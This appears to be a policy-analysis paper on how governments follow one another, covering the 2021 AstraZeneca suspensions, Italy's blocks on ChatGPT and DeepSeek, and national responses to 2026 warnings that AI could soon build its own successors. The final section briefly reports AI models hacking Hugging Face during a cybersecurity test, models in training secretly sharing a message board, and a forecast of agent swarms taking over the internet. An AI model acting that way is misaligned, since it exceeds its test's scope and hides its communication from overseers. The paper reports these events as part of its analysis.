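The early counts were reassuring because ordinary clots are common, particularly in older people. But a comparison of all clots could easily miss an increase in a rare kind, such as the clots in the brain's veins reported in Germany. If these normally affect 15 people per million each year, which is towards the upper end of published estimates, about one case would be expected among 1.6 million people in the two weeks after vaccination. Chance alone would produce seven or more only about once in 20,000 times. Regulators in many countries were watching for many conditions, so the chance of a striking cluster somewhere was higher than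 that. The German cases were still new evidence, and they gave Germany its own reason to act.

The Europe-wide rate on 18 March was about a fifth of the German rate. Several EU countries had at first limited the vaccine to younger adults, while Britain had given it to adults of all ages, so combining the data may have hidden a risk that fell mainly on the young. By 22 March the number of known brain clots had more than tripled, although the number of people vaccinated had grown by only a quarter. Publicity had probably led doctors to recognise and report more cases.

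### What officials said about following Germany

The Italian medicines regulator, AIFA (2021), cited no Italian evidence when it announced the suspension. In a short notice, it called the ban a precaution until the EMA ruled and said the decision was "in line with similar measures adopted by other European countries". The next day its director, Nicola Magrini, said that Italy had suspended the vaccine because several countries, including Germany and France, had preferred to interrupt vaccination, Reuters reported. He called the choice "a political one" and said that the vaccine was safe.

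Horowitz and Mueller (2021) based their account in *Europe’s Vaccine Suspension May Be Driven as Much by Politics as Science* on an Italian official who knew about the discussions. Germany's health minister telephoned his Italian counterpart, Roberto Speranza, to say that Germany was suspending the vaccine. Speranza then warned the prime minister, Mario Draghi, that the public pressure would be unbearable if Italy alone used a vaccine that others considered too dangerous. Officials in different capitals gave conflicting accounts of that day's calls, according to the Majorca Daily Bulletin (2021), but one senior Italian health official also told reporters that Italy had not wanted to act differently from Germany.

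The French evidence is more mixed. On 11 March the health minister, Olivier Véran, said that a suspension was not on the agenda, but four days later President Emmanuel Macron announced one (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *En France, le vaccin d’AstraZeneca suspendu à la décision de l’EMA*). However, the French regulator, ANSM, recommended the suspension on medical grounds, citing unexpected new cases in several European countries (*Suspension temporaire par mesure de précaution de l’utilisation du vaccin AstraZeneca*, 2021).

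When Véran explained the suspension to parliament on 16 March, he put less emphasis on the danger. He said France had to listen to all the EU's member states and take 48 hours so that it could return to the public with confidence, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Stratégie gouvernementale contre la pandémie de covid-19*. The Assemblée nationale's *Stratégie vaccinale* records that, in the same sitting, he acknowledged that Europe had already judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. He said France could have kept vaccinating until the EMA reported but had chosen to pause.

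Spain had some evidence of its own, because doctors there had found a case of thrombosis the weekend before. Its health minister, Carolina Darias, mentioned the rare cases, which she called "very few but very significant", and the countries that had already suspended the vaccine. But Horowitz and Mueller judged that Spain's main motive was political.

Magrini admitted that his own agency's ban was not a scientific judgement, which reflected badly on the agency and makes his account more believable. The account may still be inaccurate, since a regulator who disagreed with a decision might want to blame politicians for it. Even so, together with the official notice and the account of Speranza's warning, his admission makes the Italian case unusually good evidence that one government followed another.

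### Fear of standing alone

Italy's decision looks more like reputational herding than an information cascade. Speranza's warning about standing alone suggests this, and Italian officials do not seem to have been persuaded that the danger was real. The day after the suspension, AIFA's president, Giorgio Palù, said "There is no danger", Horowitz and Mueller reported. German ministers had some reason to think caution was popular. In a poll that the Majorca Daily Bulletin reported, 54% of Germans supported their government's decision and 39% thought it excessive.

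A common shock also contributed to the suspensions. News of the German cases reached every government at about the same time, and a careful regulator could have suspended the vaccine after reading about them even if no other country had. The French regulator may well have done this. But the shock does not fully explain the suspensions, because ten EU countries and Britain had much the same news and did not suspend the vaccine.

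Jain and Lorgelly found that the countries that paused the vaccine were richer than those that did not, with an average income per head of about $51,000 compared with $37,000, and scored higher on a ten-point democracy index (8.1 compared with 7.1). Sebhatu and colleagues similarly found that stronger democracies responded more to their neighbours' lockdowns. But rich countries may also have paused because they were better at detecting rare side effects or more confident of obtaining other vaccines.

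There is little direct evidence of why most of the smaller countries suspended the vaccine. Some may have inferred from Germany's decision that German experts knew something alarming. But they had less need to guess than governments in the basic cascade model, because Germany published the number and type of cases.

### What the EMA's opinion changed

*Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) reports that 15 of 18 European governments that had suspended the vaccine reinstated it within hours of the EMA's statement. Italy resumed vaccination at three o'clock the next afternoon. Public evidence can end a cascade, so this rapid reversal might suggest that the suspensions were a cascade.

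However, the EMA's opinion of 18 March was in one respect less reassuring than its statement two days earlier. On 16 March its director, Emer Cooke, said there was "no indication" that the vaccine had caused the clots, but on 18 March the agency accepted that it might have. Governments kept the vaccine suspended after the first statement and resumed using it after the second. The later opinion was stronger evidence, though, because the agency had reviewed the individual cases and found that the benefits outweighed the risks even if the link was real.

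The EMA's opinion also meant that no minister had to be the first to call the vaccine safe. Italy and France had announced that they would wait for it, so they could resume vaccinations together and point to the EMA if anything went wrong afterwards. A trusted assessor can therefore end reputational herding as well as a cascade, provided that governments have agreed beforehand to act on its verdict. The EMA's earlier advice to continue vaccinating could not prevent the suspensions, because it gave governments less protection from blame than a formal review did.

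After the opinion, governments made different choices. France resumed vaccination but recommended the vaccine only for people aged 55 and over, according to FHF's *Panorama affaires publiques des actualités du monde de la santé* (2021). Germany later stopped giving it to people under 60, according to a question in the Assemblée nationale. Sweden, Finland and Iceland moved towards using it only for older people, and Denmark and Norway never resumed. By Jain and Lorgelly's count, 12 of 28 countries in the EU and its closest trading partners restricted its use in younger people from April.

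Some of these differences reflected local circumstances. The Danish Health Authority's *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* explained that the possible link mattered because Denmark had its epidemic under control and other vaccines available. Giving up the vaccine therefore did less harm in Denmark than it would have in a country with many infections and few alternatives, so the two countries could reasonably decide differently on the same evidence.

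The countries that suspended the vaccine first were partly right, since the rare clots were a real side effect. By 22 March, Europe's database held 86 reports of clots in the veins of the brain or abdomen, and 18 of these patients had died. But the danger did not necessarily justify stopping vaccination during an epidemic, and in April the EMA still held that the benefits outweighed the risks overall.

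Italy gave about 200,000 fewer vaccinations because of its suspension, according to Horowitz and Mueller. At the rate of reported cases in the April review, those vaccinations would have caused fewer than one clotting case (86 / 25 million × 200,000 ≈ 0.7). Doctors probably missed some cases, and the risk was higher for younger people, so the true figure could be several times larger. Postponing a vaccination by a few days prevents a clot only if the person then receives a different vaccine or none, so the main medical benefit of the pause had to come from what regulators learned and changed, such as warnings to doctors and age limits. They could probably have done most of this while vaccination continued, as Britain did.

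### Did the suspensions damage trust?

Critics expected the suspensions to frighten people away from vaccines, while Véran hoped that a short pause would preserve their confidence. Researchers have studied the effect mainly with surveys, and the results depend on how closely they looked at the days around the suspensions.

*Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance* (Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt, 2021) used daily surveys in eight countries from 10 to 16 March. Acceptance of COVID-19 vaccines fell by 8 percentage points on average after 10 March. It fell by 11 points in the five countries that suspended the vaccine that week, but did not clearly change in Britain, Hungary and the United States. The baseline was a single day, on which roughly 70 people per country would have answered, so the exact figures are uncertain.

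The daily data also suggest that suspensions reduced vaccine acceptance abroad. Petersen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to decisions in other countries, since acceptance had started to drop before some governments acted. In Germany, France, Italy and Sweden, acceptance dropped by a further 7 points after the national suspension. A government that followed its neighbours to protect public confidence may therefore have damaged it further, although alarming news about the German cases arrived at almost the same time.

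Agosti and colleagues analysed survey responses from 35,390 unvaccinated people in 28 countries, 17 of which suspended the vaccine. Reluctance to be vaccinated rose by 5 to 7 points more in those 17 countries than in the other 11. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) found a rise of 4 points in the week after the suspensions. The rise occurred mainly among people with little trust in science, and most of it faded afterwards. Both studies used the same online survey, which recruited people largely through social media, so their results are not independent.

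Other surveys found no effect. Medical Xpress' *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness in Denmark following rare cases of blood clots* (2021) reports that 89% of people in Denmark had said in February that they would accept a vaccine, and that the figure was unchanged after the pause. Petersen and colleagues object that acceptance had been rising until 10 March, so a comparison with February could conceal a sudden fall. They also suggest that people may have become less certain but still answered yes.

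The most striking estimate is of the effect of the EMA's statement. Albanese and colleagues compared people in and around Luxembourg who completed a survey shortly before the agency's press conference with those who completed it shortly after. About 33% of the first group were willing to be vaccinated, compared with 82% of the second. But the estimate depends on only 128 respondents, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 21 to 83 percentage points. Over the whole survey, from early March to mid-April, 83% were willing, so the 33% figure may be due in large part to chance. The design also can't separate the effect of the EMA's reassurance from that of the governments' decisions to resume using the vaccine, which came within hours.

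Actual vaccination is more informative than stated intentions. Jain and Lorgelly followed vaccination over 15 weeks in 19 countries that paused the vaccine and nine that did not, adjusting for the number of doses each country received. The share of adults with a first dose was about half a percentage point lower in the countries that paused, and the share with two doses was about 1.5 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the difference for the AstraZeneca vaccine alone. The comparison leaves out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine, and people in the nine countries that did not pause had also heard about the suspensions.

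Shortages may also have hidden some loss of demand, because when vaccines are scarce, someone else usually takes a dose that a hesitant person refuses. Together, the studies suggest that the suspensions briefly made people more hesitant but had little lasting effect on how many were vaccinated.

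## Italy's blocks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy followed Germany in suspending AstraZeneca's vaccine, but it went first in blocking two AI products. Its data protection authority, the Garante, blocked the American chatbot ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in late January 2025. No other European authority blocked ChatGPT, but Taiwan, Australia, South Korea and others restricted DeepSeek within weeks. The warnings behind both blocks concerned privacy and security, not AI that speeds up its own development, so the two cases show only that AI restrictions spread in some cases but not others. They are still a useful comparison because the same authority used the same legal power both times.

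### ChatGPT in 2023

On 20 March 2023 a data breach at ChatGPT exposed some users' personal data. Ten days later the Garante's president issued an urgent order forbidding OpenAI to process the data of people in Italy. According to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023), the Garante found that OpenAI did not tell people what it collected about them, had no proper legal basis for training its models on personal data, and did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13. It also found that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. The Garante held that all of this breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. OpenAI responded by cutting off access from Italy.

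The dispute ended quickly because OpenAI cooperated. Its executives met the Garante by video on 5 April, and six days later Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. The authority would suspend the order if OpenAI met seven of them by 30 April. These seven were fairly easy to meet. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data in training, let people object to this or correct errors, and ask users their age. The harder tasks, such as a plan for verifying ages properly, had later deadlines. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023).

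Other European authorities took the warning seriously but did not copy the block. Germany's data protection commissioner said Germany could follow Italy, according to Reuters' *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force* (2023). Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). On 13 April the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, launched a task force to share information and cooperate on possible enforcement, according to the minutes of its *78th Plenary meeting* (2023). The task force published only preliminary views, in May 2024. By March 2026, the Garante was the only European authority that had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

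That decision, a fine of €15 million in November 2024, did not last either. Rome's civil court, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), annulled it on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its EU base leads cross-border cases. The court accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024, but held that it should have handed the case to Ireland's regulator the following month, when that regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the judge never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The ruling is therefore not evidence that the other authorities were right to hold back in 2023.

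### DeepSeek in 2025

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, whose app had been available worldwide only since 15 January 2025 but had already been downloaded by millions of people. On 28 January the authority asked the company what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China (Garante Privacy's *IA*). DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, had removed its app from the Italian stores, and was not subject to EU law.

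On 30 January the Garante rejected this argument, because people in Italy who had already registered could still use the website. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) held that DeepSeek had failed to answer the regulator's main questions, did not properly inform users or give a legal basis for each use of their data, and had no representative in the EU. The Garante also objected that DeepSeek stored the data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires. It did not refer to any other government's action.

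Several of these complaints resembled those against OpenAI, but the two companies replied differently. The Garante had imposed a provisional limit on OpenAI and suspended it within a month. It imposed a "definitive" limit on DeepSeek, and the block was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* reports that Italy's competition authority closed a separate case against DeepSeek in December 2025, after the company made commitments about informing users that its models can produce false statements.

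The main restrictions elsewhere differed considerably in scope and in the reasons officials gave.

| Date | Government or agency | What it restricted | Main stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2025 | US Navy | Use by its personnel | Security and ethical concerns |
| 30 January 2025 | Italy | Processing the data of anyone in Italy | Breaches of the GDPR |
| 31 January 2025 | Taiwan | Use by public bodies and critical infrastructure | Risk of data leaking to China |
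| 4 February 2025 | Australia | Use on federal government systems and devices | A threat and risk analysis |
| 15 February 2025 | South Korea's privacy regulator | New downloads of the app | Its own examination of the service |
| July 2026 | United States | Use by civilian federal agencies and their contractors | Data transfers to China, possible malware |

South Korea's measure was the closest to Italy's because it affected the general public, but it was milder. DeepSeek withdrew its app from the country's app stores on the regulator's recommendation, but existing users could keep using it, and downloads resumed in late April 2025. Several South Korean ministries had separately blocked the service on their computers.

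The American ban came much later. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published it on 19 October 2026, although the underlying order dates from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Agencies must remove existing DeepSeek products and stop buying new ones (Woollacott, 2026, *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). The ban does not cover private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*).

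Officials in these countries mainly cited concerns about DeepSeek itself, not Italy's decision. South Korea's regulator had tested the service and found weaknesses in how it handled data. Australia referred to an analysis but did not publish it, so other governments could not tell how much testing the ban was based on. Italy's medicines regulator, by contrast, had openly cited other countries' measures when it suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine, but a government may also follow others without admitting it. The absence of any reference to Italy is therefore only weak evidence that Italy had no influence.

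### Why DeepSeek restrictions spread

The two cases differ less when one compares similar measures. Italy restricted a company's service to the whole public, whereas most of the governments that restricted DeepSeek only told their own staff not to use it. Italy had issued no such instruction, so they could hardly have copied it from the Garante's order. Among European privacy regulators, Italy's imposed a block both times, while the others mostly investigated. The nearest exception came in June 2025, when Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content. This was a request for the app stores to act and did not itself block the service.

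Device bans spread more easily than public blocks partly because they are less disruptive. Officials who lose access to DeepSeek can use another chatbot, while a public block deprives millions of people of a service and may provoke a lawsuit. A government can therefore justify a device ban at a lower probability of risk. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that a chatbot poses a serious security risk, and its own tests are right two times in three. If its threshold for a device ban is 1%, it will impose one even after a reassuring test, which lowers the probability to 2.6%. If its threshold for a public block is 10%, even an alarming test isn't enough, because it raises the probability only to 9.5%.

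With thresholds like these, every government would ban the chatbot from official devices and none would block it for the public, regardless of what their tests found or what other governments did. An observer would then learn nothing about the chatbot from twenty device bans beyond the suspicion these governments already shared. An observer who counted the bans as twenty separate findings of danger would make the same mistake as the naive followers in Eyster and Rabin's model.

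Ease cannot be the whole explanation, because banning ChatGPT from official devices would have been easy too. Governments even had a precedent. The United States, Britain and Australia all ordered TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, off government devices between late February and early April 2023, around the time Italy blocked ChatGPT. They did not extend those bans to ChatGPT, an American product, after Italy's warning. Suspicion of Chinese technology therefore probably mattered a great deal, and the TikTok precedent made it easy to act on.

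Earlier restrictions on technology products clearly shaped those on DeepSeek. Australia justified its order in almost the same terms it had used for TikTok, citing extensive data collection and exposure to a foreign government's orders that conflict with Australian law. Taiwan relied on 2019 rules against technology products that endanger national security. American procurement rules already prohibited TikTok on government and contractor systems and provided for orders to exclude or remove other products, according to a summary by the federal personnel agency, OPM. Any copying between governments may therefore have happened years earlier, when they adopted these measures. In 2025, each could apply its own rules to a new Chinese product without following another country's example.

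Suspicion of DeepSeek had a factual basis, since the company stored users' data in China. Woollacott reports that DHS pointed out in its notice that Chinese intelligence agencies have broad legal authority to access private companies' systems there. But the American ban also covers technology that other companies build with DeepSeek's models. A copy running on an American server need not send anything to China, so the case for banning those products depends more on the fear that the models themselves contain malware or other weaknesses. Woollacott mentions that researchers found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, but flaws in the app are not evidence about the models. Commercial rivalry may have added to the pressure. Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, notes that American companies have long accused Chinese rivals of "distilling" their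 models, or training on their outputs.

A common shock helps explain why the early restrictions came so close together. DeepSeek became famous in the last week of January 2025, and on 29 January the security firm Wiz reported that one of the company's databases, which included users' chat histories, was open to anyone on the internet. Every government's security staff could read the report that day. The US Navy had acted before that, so Italy's order cannot have prompted all of the restrictions. But ChatGPT had also become famous quickly and had a data breach, and restrictions did not spread, so such a shock was not enough by itself.

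### What the task force changed

The EDPB's task force gave European regulators a way to respond to ChatGPT without copying Italy's block. Some were waiting for its recommendations, according to GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. A regulator could tell critics that it was investigating jointly with the others, which protected it from blame for inaction without the risks of a block.

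But the task force was not created until two weeks after the Garante's order. AstraZeneca suspensions had spread across most of the EU in less time than that, so other regulators had time to block ChatGPT. They also had the legal power, because OpenAI did not yet have a lead regulator in the EU, a role Ireland's authority later took on. The task force probably helped to prevent later blocks, but it cannot explain why other regulators held back in the first two weeks. They may have found the privacy breaches too minor to justify an emergency order.

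DeepSeek provides a rough second test of whether joint investigation restrains copying. In February 2025 the EDPB widened the task force's remit from ChatGPT to AI enforcement in general. DeepSeek had no office outside China, according to Italy's competition authority, AGCM, so every national regulator could again act for itself, and again nearly all chose not to block it. This is consistent with joint investigation restraining copying, but equally consistent with privacy regulators seldom issuing emergency bans. The rapid restrictions came mostly from ministries and security agencies, which were not part of the task force.

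Italy's settlement with OpenAI also gave other regulators less reason to act. Siegmann and Anderljung write that rules can spread either because other governments adopt them or because companies change their products in several markets when one market requires it. The second seems to have happened with ChatGPT, which returned with "enhanced transparency and rights for European users", according to a Garante statement reported by the broadcaster DW. Regulators elsewhere in Europe therefore got some of the benefits of Italy's block without imposing one, an influence that a count of national bans would miss.

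Joint investigation can also give regulators a shared reason to do nothing. Three years after the task force began, most participating regulators had published no verdict on ChatGPT. The delay was not necessarily the task force's fault, since OpenAI's Irish subsidiary may have stalled some national cases after February 2024, as the Cross-Border Data Forum suggests.

### How much similar AI policies reveal

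Researchers who compare many countries also struggle to separate influence from independent agreement. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded the goals, methods and principles in 74 national AI strategies. They found that 71 supported AI research and 68 supported the ethical use of AI, but the strategies differed much more on human rights and public participation. From this they infer that governments have less and less room to develop AI policy independently.

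The figures only weakly support that conclusion. A government that publishes an AI strategy will almost certainly favour AI research, whether or not it has read anyone else's strategy. Faveri and Bhasin themselves warn that without close attention to timing, analysts may see communication or coercion where governments responded independently to the same problem.

Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, tested for one possible trace of copying. They compared 17 registers in which governments or international bodies list the AI systems that public agencies use. For each pair, they took all the kinds of information that at least one register requests and calculated the share that both request. If officials had borrowed from recent examples, registers created within two years of each other should have overlapped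 more than those created further apart. Das and Guha found no significant difference and no clear regional pattern. With only 17 registers, however, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

They also argue that similarity alone cannot show how a policy spread. Researchers need evidence of links between the adopters, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance, membership of the same professional network, or officials' own accounts of their choices. Officials' accounts provide such evidence for Italy's vaccine suspension, but there is little for the DeepSeek restrictions. The clearest example of borrowing in the DeepSeek cases is Australia's reuse of its own reasoning about TikTok, which does not link its decision to Italy's.

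## National responses to the AI acceleration warnings of 2026

Who influenced whom is better documented for governments' responses to the 2026 warnings than for the DeepSeek restrictions. Leaders told reporters how they had recruited one another, and President Donald Trump publicly explained why he would not join them. There is much less evidence of what any government knew about the danger or why most governments did nothing.

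### June: a warning, a cut-off and a summit lunch

In early June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, though this does not mean that progress was eight times as fast. Anthropic wrote that AI able to develop its own successor did not yet exist and was not inevitable, but could arrive sooner than most institutions were prepared for. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the company wanted AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case that happened.

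About a week later, the US government stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two newest models. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes the ban to a fear that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and notes that officials had to use export control law because the country has no safety law specific to AI. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that officials had still not told Anthropic the reason when the ban ended, and that the ban followed a Pentagon decision to label the company a supply chain risk. Both accounts could be right if officials had a specific fear but did not share it with Anthropic.

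The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of its security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Customers began to regain access the next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Neither account connects the ban with AI that speeds up its own development. But an official abroad who read Anthropic's warning one week and saw Washington cut off Anthropic's models the next could easily have connected the two. Without an explanation, that official could naturally have assumed that American testers had confirmed the warning.

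No other government appears to have copied the ban. Other governments had little to copy, because the ban was meant to keep foreigners from accessing American models and they were themselves affected by it.

On 17 June, G7 leaders had lunch with AI executives at their summit in Évian, France. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an international forum, possibly led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 governments created after the financial crisis and which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. Trump told reporters that AI was "both great and could be bad" and that the United States was leading China in it, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI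 rules*.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that countries and companies at the lunch had begun to agree on the forum. OpenAI had proposed it, so he may have overstated the agreement. He also said that common standards could help other countries keep their access to frontier models. A single American order had just shown how easily they could lose that access, so if the leaders agreed with him, they had a reason to want standards whether or not they believed Anthropic's warning.

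### September: Amodei's essay and the executives who backed it

Over the summer, governments had concrete events to react to as well as forecasts. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August commentary by thezvi, the hack led to the discovery that models in training had been using what amounted to a shared message board for months, and many people were far more alarmed afterwards. Also in August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns. In the second week of September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI.

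On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an immediate slowdown. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The earliest date in that forecast is March 2027, so it is too early to judge its accuracy.

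Amodei's view hardened over several months. In an earlier policy essay, he had treated Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding security flaws, as proof that AI had become a tool of national strategic importance, and had written that serious risks from AI acting autonomously "may not be far behind". By September he thought investing in safety was no longer enough, and developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access its employees had, whatever its rivals did. He also wanted democracies to agree on safety standards and then seek arrangements with authoritarian governments.

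Rival executives backed him the same day, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Garekar adds that Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement.

How much a government should have learned from the executives' warnings depends on whether each executive had his own evidence. In the earlier worked example, one lab's alarm raises the probability of danger from 10% to 18%. Three labs' alarms would raise it to 47% if each lab had reached its conclusion independently, but it would stay at 18% if the other two labs were only repeating the first.

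The replies look like repetition, but the phrase "pace the frontier" and the idea behind it were older than the essay. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Altman adopted the phrase from Amodei, according to Brewster (2026) in *'Dario is right'*. Both the phrase and the idea appear in the July letter from AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures at one stage. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, commented that Hassabis was among the prominent figures who had already publicly supported the ability to slow down.

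OpenAI had also taken steps besides the delay to Astra. Altman told *Fortune* that safety concerns would keep the company from going public until at least 2027 and that its officials had discussed pausing tests, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The interview was published the same day as Amodei's essay, so Altman may well have given it before reading the essay.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore seem to have been worried already, and the essay probably determined the timing of their leaders' statements more than it shaped their views. Their evidence still overlapped a good deal. All of them knew about the Hugging Face hack, and staff from rival labs had signed the same letter. In the example, the right probability would lie between 18% and 47%, and an official without access to the labs couldn't narrow that range much.

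Some critics thought the executives agreed because they had the same commercial interests. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. After the essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and a law that would let the government block unsafe models. Both measures could hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. Musk also had a business reason to agree, because Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

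Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than social media posts. OpenAI gives something up by delaying a model and a stock market listing, as does any company that opens itself to outside evaluators. But OpenAI did not slow down in every area. On 29 September it launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

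The industry was also divided. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown, though his company would presumably sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Neither side had a disinterested expert whose word could settle the matter for outsiders.

### Why Washington dismissed the idea

Speaking at his golf resort in Ireland the next day, Trump called the warnings exaggerated, blamed unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 14 September he told a conference by telephone that it was all a hoax and that robots would not take over the world. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate.

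The remark about robots is a judgement about the danger, whereas the argument about China concerns the harm from slowing down and would be a reason not to act even if the danger were fairly likely. If falling behind China made needless action ten times as harmful as in the worked example, the decision threshold would rise from 10% to 53%. Independent alarms from three labs would then not be enough to justify action, because they raise the probability only to 47%.

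Other governments therefore could not infer from Trump's dismissal that American officials had examined the models and found nothing alarming. David Sacks, who co-chairs a presidential council on science and technology, wrote to the executives, "I don't see what you see in the lab," and added that he would support them if they slowed down because their unreleased models frightened them. He was speaking for himself, and government testers may have known more.

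Sacks also told the companies to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. This misses the main point of the July letter, whose signatories wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A lab that paused by itself would lose customers to its rivals, which would continue the research that worried it. Sacks replied in effect that liability for a damaging cyberattack already gave companies a selfish reason for caution. It does, but a company has to weigh the risk of a lawsuit against the near certainty of falling behind its rivals.

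Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and took the executives' call as a sign of a hoax. It could equally be a sign that they meant what they said. Sacks's accusation was more coherent. He said they were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer competitors. Even if he was right about their motive, the warning could still be true.

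Trump then rejected any international scheme for governing AI in his speech to the United Nations on 22 September. A week later he gathered the heads of the largest American AI companies at the White House for what he called a "morally binding" agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the agreement, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The one-page accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

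The commitments are voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu calls the accord a formal endorsement of self-regulation and reports that Amodei, who signed it, described it as only "a start". Still, Trump would have had little reason to ask for outside audits if he had thought there was no risk. He seems to have objected more to a slowdown and foreign supervision than to the idea that AI is risky. He may also have wanted to reassure voters, who were growing uneasy about AI a few weeks before the midterm elections.

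### Who signed the September call

On 21 September the Norwegian and Finnish leaders and colleagues from several continents issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted companies to submit to mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also proposed that UN members explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

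Reports differ on how many countries signed. The Finnish page lists 22 signatories. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and the other 21 signed for 20 countries, as Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

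A day later, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number as 21 plus the Commission. By 24 September the number was 22 in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI. The call remained open to other leaders, so one or two countries may have joined in the meantime. But both figures also fit the original list if they count people instead of countries, because 21 signatories represented national governments and von der Leyen was the 22nd. The apparent growth from 20 to 22 is therefore poor evidence that the call was attracting followers.

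France joined the effort late and had not signed the call by 22 September, although President Emmanuel Macron was discussing AI regulation with Carney while it was being developed. Macron also pressed for stronger controls at the UN that week.

*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report of 23 September, gives the best account of the recruiting. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the reporters that he texted Carney about the plan and received an answer within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in."

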